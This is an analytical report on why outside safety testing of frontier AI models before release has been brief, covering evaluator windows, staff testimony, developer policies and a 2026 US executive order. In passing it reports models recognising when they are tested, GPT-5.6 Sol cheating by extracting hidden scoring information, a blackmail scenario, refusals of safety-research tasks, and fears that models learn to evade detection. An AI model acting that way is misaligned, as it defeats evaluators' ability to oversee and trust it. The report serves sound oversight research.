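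Time was part of the problem, but Apollo might have finished its assessment in the same window if the model had been easier to fool. Apollo's summary doesn't mention that it asked for more days or that Anthropic refused. The episode does show that Anthropic was willing to launch without the finished assessment.

UK AISI worked on the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and did report findings. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if its developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety-research tasks, against 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models.

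However, Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests when asked. It picked out the simulation 80% of the time when shown a simulated conversation and a real one. UK AISI warned that this ability made its results harder to interpret. It also said it had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and hadn't tested other routes to harm. It didn't blame the three-day window for these gaps. An evaluator with little time can at least choose a question it can answer with its existing tests, though Apollo seems to have decided that it couldn't do this.

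Anthropic's own researchers could use white-box access to study the model's awareness of tests. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, only one of which implied a test, and used the difference to find patterns associated with being tested. They then suppressed these patterns and reran their behavioural tests. Suppressing one pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. But misbehaviour stayed near zero in three staged scenarios, one involving blackmail.

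An outside evaluator with the same tools might learn something useful without spending weeks on more convincing tests. Apollo's summary doesn't specify how deep its access went.

### What more days would have changed

METR wrote that it did its work on o3 "over only three weeks" and most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. In a passage that miclchen quotes, Anthropic said the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 involved "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

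Short tests can still be useful. UK AISI's assessments of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 drew Anthropic's attention to the models' refusals to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and reduced refusals on its own test from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. An evaluation of a few days therefore led to an improvement, though only in the next release.

Other obstacles would have remained however long the evaluator had. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts the model extracted hidden information about how METR would score its answers. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts:

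| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Running the same tasks for another week would have produced more cheating to classify. METR would have needed tasks harder to exploit, and building them can take far longer than a typical testing window.

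METR also worried that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because the work requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Extra days would therefore help only if the evaluator had that access.

The loss is greater when an evaluator gets no access before release. Charnock and colleagues explain that the public version's safeguards can hide a model's full abilities, and its usage limits can prevent an evaluator from collecting enough data. Any dangerous ability the evaluator does find is already available to the public.

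### Launches after March 2026

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio finished. OpenAI also lists results from CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular, a security company.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, before release, nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on how the model handled real work. A company that lets so many outsiders use an unreleased model is probably not very worried about what ordinary use reveals, which weakens secrecy as an explanation for short black-box tests. The early access is much weaker evidence about white-box access, or about versions without safeguards, which early customers have no obvious need for. The developer also has a commercial reason to accept some exposure, because early customers help it improve and sell its product.

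Outside testing continued with later models. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without some restrictions, and access to its unedited reasoning, but METR's report doesn't give the length of the testing window. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks. According to a British government spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 22 September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, produced in partnership with Anthropic.

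These cases identify some of the testers but don't give dates for the testing periods, so they add nothing to the table and can't show whether testing time grew or shrank after April. A report produced in partnership with a developer also doesn't always mean that testing took place before launch. METR dates its GPT-4o report to August 2024, almost three months after that model came out.

Launches have also become harder to date. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a preview before making it generally available, and it described the testing before general availability as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". That period combined human red-teaming with automated testing, so its length may not match the time any outside evaluator had. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and planned to widen access over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches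 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. An evaluator who starts work between the two stages is testing the model after the first customers have access but before the wider release.

UK AISI had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. IT Pro noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported a second case. The White House had asked developers to hold models back from British testers, but the Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to a report carried on 12 October in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On the same day, Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given an assurance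 that the institute would keep its early access.

### Why the windows were short

In a few cases, exact dates allow a comparison of testing with the launch schedule. The figures below are in calendar days and use the system card's date for GPT-5.5 and the date of METR's published report for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model and evaluator | From first access to release | From end of testing or first draft of results to release |
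|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, METR | 9 days | 3 days |
| GPT-5, METR | 28 days | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 11 days | About 4 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | 15 days | 5 days |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 21 days | 14 days |

In all five cases, outside testers got the model no more than four weeks before release. We would expect this if developers fit testing into an existing launch plan. But developers may have had nothing close to the final model to share earlier. METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests this, since the model was still changing two weeks before publication.

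SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before the release, which is harder to explain by a deadline. There seems to have been time for another week of testing if SecureBio had wanted it. OpenAI may have needed those two weeks to study the results and prepare the release, or SecureBio may have completed everything it planned to do.

A launch date also can't fully explain why evaluators of the same model had different amounts of time. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.6 and UK AISI had three working days, although the launch date was 5 February for both. Contracts, security arrangements, the choice of tests and the evaluators' staffing could all cause such a difference. Neither METR's diary nor Apollo's summary records whether the evaluator asked for more days, or what the developer replied.

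## What developers, staff and testers give as reasons

Most of the people inside and outside the companies who have told reporters why they had so little time for these tests blame the launch schedule. Nearly all of these accounts are about OpenAI, and many of the speakers were anonymous.

### Staff and testers on short tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from several months to days for both its own staff and outside groups. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reposted the article, which drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. People familiar with the matter attributed the cut to "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. One person testing o3 said OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because demand had grown. Some of o3's testers reportedly had less than a week, compared with six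 months for GPT-4's testers. One of the GPT-4 testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Some of the eight may have had grievances against OpenAI. The Financial Times did not say how many of them worked there, or how many named competition as the cause. The contrast between the two models is also sharper than the published testing periods suggest, since METR had about three weeks with o3.

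OpenAI agreed that its tests took less time, but said this was because it had made them more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson later suggested to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that talk of reduced testing wasn't "very fair".

Automation can explain why a company finishes its own tests sooner, but not why outside groups, which bring their own tests, should need fewer days. OpenAI automated partly for speed, writing in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, that it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". It attributed the faster releases to technical advances that let it improve models with less training, and didn't mention pressure from rivals.

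An earlier case, the testing of GPT-4o, is better documented. In a 2024 Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The team did the tests in one week. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, said publicly that he had seen a pattern of rushing safety work to meet a shipping date.

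A representative of the team that ran the tests partly agreed with these critics of the company. He said a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had decided not to work that way again. His account deserves more weight than the complaints because he had reason to make the process look orderly. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

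The one-week figure covers only the tests under OpenAI's new framework, so it doesn't contradict the two and a half months that red-teamers had with versions of GPT-4o before launch. The representative also said his team had rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as it had the model. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team therefore seems to have had so little time because the launch date was fixed and the model wasn't ready until shortly before it. None of the people quoted said why the leaders had chosen that date.

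The need to keep secrets from outsiders can't easily explain why OpenAI allowed only a week for these tests, because its own staff ran them. The Financial Times described a similar cut in testing time for employees and outside groups, which suggests that the same pressure affected both. Worries about leaks could still have limited what the outside groups could see.

Testers made similar complaints more than a year later. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that "some testers" said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name them or say how many there were. The Financial Times had reported a
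 fall from months to days, rather than from weeks to days, a year earlier. The two reports may describe different testers, or the time allowed for testing may have lengthened in between.

Axios also reported that researchers often get a single connection to a model, share it with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. A week of this kind of access allows less testing than a week of unrestricted use. The limits might save computing power, or they might restrict how much an outsider can learn about the model.

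Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies let testers in voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all followed from this. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill can't easily insist on more time, whether the developer refuses because it is in a hurry or because it is cautious.

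If Chan is right, evaluators also have a reason to keep their complaints private. That may be why METR's diary and Apollo's summary record no request for more days. Testers who do complain stand to gain from more access, although Chan, who has left the field's main evaluator, stands to gain less.

Some constraints have little to do with developers' motives. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Extra days with a model would not remove that expense.

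### Testimony in court

Named witnesses gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, sought tens of billions of dollars and the removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor to his own company, xAI.

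Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" during her time there. NeuronFeed reported that she also said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell left after OpenAI disbanded her team, so she may have resented the company's change of direction.

Another witness, former board member Tasha McCauley, said Altman had told the board that three versions of a model had passed through that safety board, when only one had. Courthouse News reported that she described a "pattern of dishonesty" in his leadership. McCauley was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so she had an interest in defending that decision.

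Both accounts suggest that OpenAI didn't always complete its own safety reviews before a product reached users. But neither episode involved an outside evaluator, and Microsoft's deployment in India may reflect poor coordination between the two companies as much as haste at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, so they weren't choosing evidence to explain why tests were short.

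Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", rejected the claim that the company had abandoned safety for profit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company rushed its tests.

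Staff and testers see deadlines at first hand, but few take part in the contract talks that decide what outsiders may see. We would expect them to talk more about time than about secrecy, even if both mattered. The two newspaper reports may also share sources, so we can't count them as eleven independent witnesses. However, OpenAI could have told the Financial Times that it kept outside tests short to protect trade secrets, a respectable reason for a company to give, but it cited efficiency instead. This is slight evidence against secrecy as the main reason, though efficiency makes a company look better than either secrecy or haste.

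### Leaks, and the release date as a secret

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, wanted developers to allow more testing. In 2024 he discussed the drawbacks developers might face if they let outside evaluators test unreleased models, including exposed secrets and demands on staff time. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its side. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but couldn't see why ordinary access through an API would be.

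The other cost was leaks. Evaluators might reveal product information, such as a model's features or release date. They might also expose what the model can do or how it misbehaves. Stein-Perlman worked out these costs himself rather than hearing them from developers, and he called them unclear, so his list is weak evidence of developers' actual motives. But he was arguing for more access, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the case against it.

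Only some of these leaks concern trade secrets, such as information about features or capabilities that helps rivals respond. The worry that a demonstration of misbehaviour will leak is closer to the fear of bad findings.

A release date is a commercial secret that loses its value on launch day. A rival that learns the date early could bring forward its own launch, announce something the same morning or cut its prices. The developer would then lose attention and customers, the same losses it fears from a delay. In the earlier example of two firms and one audit, a leaked date would count towards the secrecy cost s, because the leak comes from letting outsiders in. But a leak would do the most damage when rivals are close, which is also when the competitive loss D is largest.

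A developer worried about its release date leaking might bring outsiders in late and give them only a few days, much as a developer in a hurry would. The longer outsiders know that a launch is coming, the more chances they have to reveal it.

The Financial Times article itself contained such a leak, from people familiar with the matter who said that o3 might come out as early as the following week. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, because the company had already announced the model. It is not publicly known whether the sources were employees or testers.

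Still, this worry probably doesn't explain much, since the many partners who tried GPT-5.5 early presumably also knew that a launch was near. Late access is also a poor way to hide the launch date, because an evaluator who receives a model a week before launch can guess the date more closely than one who receives an early checkpoint three months before. The evaluator with the early checkpoint does have longer to reveal that the model exists. Hiding the model's internal workings wouldn't keep either the date or the model secret, because evaluators would still know they were testing a new model.

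### Policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also put their concern about rivals in writing. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line.

The full framework allows less than that line suggests. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a system with weaker safeguards. It could then adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area", but only if it announced the change publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's, and it would have to publish enough information to support that claim.

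The clause concerns protections such as filters and monitoring, not the length of tests. The framework still requires automated tests of every covered model before release. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that its own safeguards can reduce the total risk by less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, not that it would lose sales. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted room to respond to a rival's conduct, but not that it would shorten an audit to keep up.

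In the same document, OpenAI said it would bring in third parties for models that warranted deeper testing, "when available and feasible". "Feasible" could refer to time, money, security or a shortage of evaluators. OpenAI also reserved the right to redact published results to protect intellectual property.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It explained in the 2026 version that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that unilateral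 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It uses "highly capable" for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
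| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Safety at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it reaches that standard |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises to wait when rivals are too far behind to benefit from its delay, or when they are just as careful. It makes no such promise in a close race against less careful rivals, where it would lose the most by waiting. We would expect this pattern from a company that resists delay because of competition. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

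Anthropic has reasons to describe its motives this way. An argument about the safety of the whole industry sounds better than one about revenue, and dropping the pledge gave the company more commercial freedom. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it more plainly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The pledge also concerned pauses of unknown length while the company built safeguards, so a developer that refuses to stop for a year might well accept three weeks of outside testing.

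The policy allows more access to secrets. Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and may remove trade secrets from the public versions. But if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic says it won't withhold material from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers must keep details such as the model's architecture and size confidential, but may publish anything else, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

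Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the review need not delay a launch because the reports don't accompany each new model. Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before its board considers a report, but it hasn't committed to that. On paper, it is more willing to show outsiders confidential material than to let their timetable delay a decision. However, it promises them only a report it has written itself and some time for follow-up questions, not the model's weights or training data, which it has more reason to guard.

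## The 2026 negotiation over a 90-day, 30-day or 14-day federal review

In May and June 2026, AI companies and the White House argued over how long the US government could review a powerful new model before its developer released it. A draft executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14. President Trump cancelled the signing, and twelve days later he signed Executive Order 14409, which allowed up to 30. Almost nothing else in the text changed, so the episode comes unusually close to testing whether developers object to the delay or the exposure that a review involves.

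### How 90 days became 30

The order grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was very good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about the model. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that past government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from developers, and that officials now felt ready to examine models themselves.

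Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that industry officials began receiving details of the draft on Tuesday 19 May. The length of the review was already in dispute. One version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. They didn't name the companies, and neither did later accounts of the 14-day proposal in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* and The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*.

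Trump called off the signing on Thursday 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, that it "could've been a blocker", and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, AI companies and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, had warned that a 90-day review would be too burdensome. Officials worked on the order through a weekend and discussed it at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the new version that night. People familiar with the talks told WIRED that he felt there was enough industry support for 30 days. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June.

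### What changed in the text

Politico seems to have been the first to publish the May draft, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. The table compares the draft with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets.

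| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered frontier model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| End of the access period | Planned release to "other trusted partners" | Same |
| Protection of secrets | "Appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure | Same |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | Same |
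| Choice of covered models | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified benchmarks | Same |
| Lead agencies | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Same |
| Role of the Commerce Department | Lead agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |
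| Crimes committed with AI | Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting them | Same |

The other differences are minor wording changes, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found the same two notable changes, to the length of the review and to Commerce's role.

The order's no-licensing and confidentiality clauses both appear word for word in the draft that Gizmodo printed, and PPC Land (2026) quotes the same wording from Politico's copy. Some reports still gave the impression that industry had also won new protection against licensing. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* mentioned the two clauses while describing how the order had weakened terms that industry opposed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive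 order* (2026) cited a source who said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the no-licensing clause. They may have secured it before 21 May or stopped someone from removing it afterwards, but in either case the clause can't explain why Trump signed in June what he had refused to sign in May.

In both the draft and the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although WIRED and O'Brien both described them as coming before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A developer that followed the whole procedure would give its model to the government first, then to the partners, and then to the public, but the order doesn't specify how long the partners' stage lasts.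 Because the scheme is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, a developer could also give the government a week, or no early access at all.

### What each length would have meant for a launch

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The next table shows the latest date a government review could have begun without delaying that launch. The order didn't exist then and might not have covered this model, so the dates are only an illustration.

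| Length of review | Latest start with no partner stage | Latest start with two weeks for partners |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 22 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 |
| 30 days | 6 January 2026 | 23 December 2025 |
| 90 days | 7 November 2025 | 24 October 2025 |

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January. A 14-day review with no partner stage would have required a checkpoint only two days earlier, and a 30-day review would have required one in early January. For a 90-day review, Anthropic would have had to hand over a version of Opus 4.6 before it launched Opus 4.5. If it had nothing worth testing by then, it would have had to postpone the launch of Opus 4.6.

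OpenAI gave METR its first GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before launch, so a developer can sometimes fit nearly 30 days of pre-release access into its existing schedule. Sacks made a similar point about the signed order in a statement quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), writing that labs could now "comply with the voluntary framework without delaying new model releases". That may be optimistic for a developer that also has to allow time for partners, but Sacks explicitly gave release dates as his reason for preferring 30 days.

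The negotiation is unusually direct evidence that developers resist audits because of delay. Testers have often had both little time and shallow access, but here the promised protection of secrets stayed the same while the review's length fell by two thirds, and Trump signed. None of the reported objections from companies or Sacks concerned trade secrets.

Secrecy may still have mattered in this episode, however. Cutting the delay alone can win over a firm that also cares about secrecy, as in the earlier example where the secrecy cost s and the competitive loss D are both 3.

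The companies may also have stopped raising secrecy because the order already included a confidentiality clause. The Record reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the first version of the order, which may explain why the clause was there. If so, some companies still objected to the review's length after the government had promised to protect their secrets. Developers might likewise object to the length of audits even if confidentiality-protecting tools worked well.

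But a promise of "appropriate" protection is much weaker than a technical guarantee. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that sensitive details about models held in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said participating companies might face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The order doesn't specify how deep the government's access should be, so companies could leave that argument for the later talks about the framework.

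A shorter review also makes confidentiality somewhat easier to maintain, because officials who hold a model for 30 days instead of 90 have less time to leak its abilities or launch date.

### Who opposed the draft and who supported it

Sacks's role in stopping the first version is fairly clear. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that he argued at the last minute that the order could be too burdensome for a fast-changing industry, although officials had briefed him on it days before.

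It is less clear what Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied this, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and had spoken to Trump only after Trump declined to sign it. Gulf News reported that Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

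OpenAI supported the May draft, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Their support despite the draft's 90-day limit suggests that not every developer resists review in proportion to its length. They could still have wanted a shorter review, and may have been among the companies that asked for 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the order after it was signed, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already favoured the draft, so their praise doesn't show that the shorter period changed their position.

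Anthropic had another reason to want a rule, because the alternative to a 90-day limit may have been an indefinite hold. Kahn described the government's treatment of Mythos as a kind of ad hoc licensing and noted press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from offering the model to more companies.

Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors, so they would have had to change more to take part. If the two men did lobby against the draft, this may be partly why. The reports don't establish whether either objected to the length of the review in particular.

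### Other reasons for the cancelled signing

People had several complaints about the draft besides the length of the review. If one of these had been decisive, the June text would probably have addressed it.

| Complaint | What changed by 2 June |
|---|---|
| Review would slow American companies in their race with China | Maximum length fell from 90 days to 30 |
| Treasury lacked the expertise to lead | Nothing |
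| Companies might be unable to share models with allied testers during the review | No new wording, but the review became shorter |
| A voluntary review would turn into licensing | Nothing in the text |
| The review might apply to too many models | Nothing in the text, though Sacks described an understanding |

Treasury's role is the easiest of these to discount. A tech industry source told Axios it wasn't clear why the department was involved, since other agencies usually handle security flaws, but Trump signed with Treasury still in the leading role.

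The complaint about China is largely about delay, because an American rule can't make Chinese developers wait. American companies could therefore lose ground to Chinese developers under a longer review, even if every American company took part.

Fear of licensing is harder to separate from the length of the review. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks told Trump the voluntary vetting would act as de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration might make it mandatory. This fear could explain why anyone fought over a voluntary maximum. A company that is free to offer two weeks loses little from a 90-day maximum unless it expects officials to treat 90 days as normal, or a later government to require it.

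A company might also object to even a quick licensing process, because it would lose the final decision on whether to launch. The June order included nothing new to ease that concern. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry. He thought the order was otherwise much like earlier drafts and still left companies worried that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

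Besides the cut to 30 days, Sacks may have won a concession that doesn't appear in the text. In an X post quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that participants had agreed to apply the order only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version. Axios' source also credited him with an agreement to cover only advanced models. The May draft already limited review to models above a threshold, so it is unclear how much of this was new. A company will mind the length of each review less if it expects the government to review only one model in five.

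Trump might also have become willing to sign the order whatever the length of the review. WIRED reported that Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, worked with Bessent and the national cyber director to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it couldn't delay an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had publicly urged him to have powerful models tested before release. A shorter period may have let him sign nearly the same document without seeming to back down. Sacks, who had delayed the order, also had an interest in describing the change as large.

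One source told Axios that Trump cancelled the signing mainly because he "just hates regulation". Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would do little to address that objection. Gizmodo also mentions reports that Trump called off the signing because leading chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

Still, the only part of the review that changed between the two texts was its length, and some companies had asked for a shorter review. This is good evidence that some developers cared about the time, but weaker evidence that they cared about it more than secrecy, since nobody offered them a 90-day review with stronger protection for their secrets.

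The concession may have made the reviews less useful. The Congressional Research Service noted that a review might be too short to identify potential risks. By one tester's account, GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which would have been within a 90-day review but after the end of a 30-day one.

### From the order to the framework

The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to set the benchmarks and design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models it reviews. The framework itself wasn't classified, but the White House declined to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported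 on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how firm the 30-day limit is. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) pointed out that nobody had publicly defined when the period starts, when the government may extend it, or what happens when it runs out. De Mooy's example was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had a two-week restricted rollout that summer. She proposed a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. A developer that mainly fears delay might prefer a firm 45-day limit to a 30-day limit that officials can extend.

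De Mooy also wanted developers to be able to predict, before training ended, whether the government would review their model. The large companies that saw a draft may find this easier than others. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions, and that more than 25 organisations had asked it to publish the framework. A company that learns late that its model needs review can't fit the 30 days into its schedule and may have to delay a finished product.

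The complaint about allied testers turned out to have some basis in September, when the White House reportedly made its short-lived request that developers withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. It is unclear whether the request relied on the June order, which doesn't specify whether an ally's testers count as "trusted partners".

Consecutive reviews can make the total wait longer than the stated limit. If US agencies took 30 days and UK AISI then took the eight days it had with Opus 4.5, the two reviews would last 38 days. Testing at the same time would take only 30 days, but more people would have the model at once. A developer more worried about leaks than delay might therefore prefer that one government finish before the other begins.

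### Staffing, publication and outside auditors

A short review also needs enough people to carry it out. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, which the government had recently renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The NSA has the larger role in deciding which models the order covers, so CAISSI's weakness doesn't necessarily make the reviews poor. But if the government lacks testers, part of a company's 30 days could pass without much testing.

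CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on models, according to De Mooy. This removes some of the risk that bad findings become public, so developers that accept a 30-day federal review might still resist a 30-day review by an independent evaluator that publishes its results. De Mooy asked the government to release yearly figures on how many models it reviews and how long the reviews take. Those figures would also help test Sacks's prediction that 30 days wouldn't delay releases.

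Later federal measures dealt more with how companies run their systems than with how long officials may examine a model. In October, government agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists using independent external auditors among the recommended preparations.

On 3 December, the administration met companies that had signed Trump's September AI accord, including Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

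No milestone in the statement requires a developer to hold back a finished model for a set number of days. If Musk and Zuckerberg did help to stop the May draft, their companies' agreement to hire auditors fits the idea that developers mind ongoing oversight less than a wait before launch. But the statement doesn't specify how much the auditors will see. A company that chooses its own auditor may be able to limit the auditor's access, and so protect its secrets as well as its launch dates.

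## What a delayed launch has cost in the AI market

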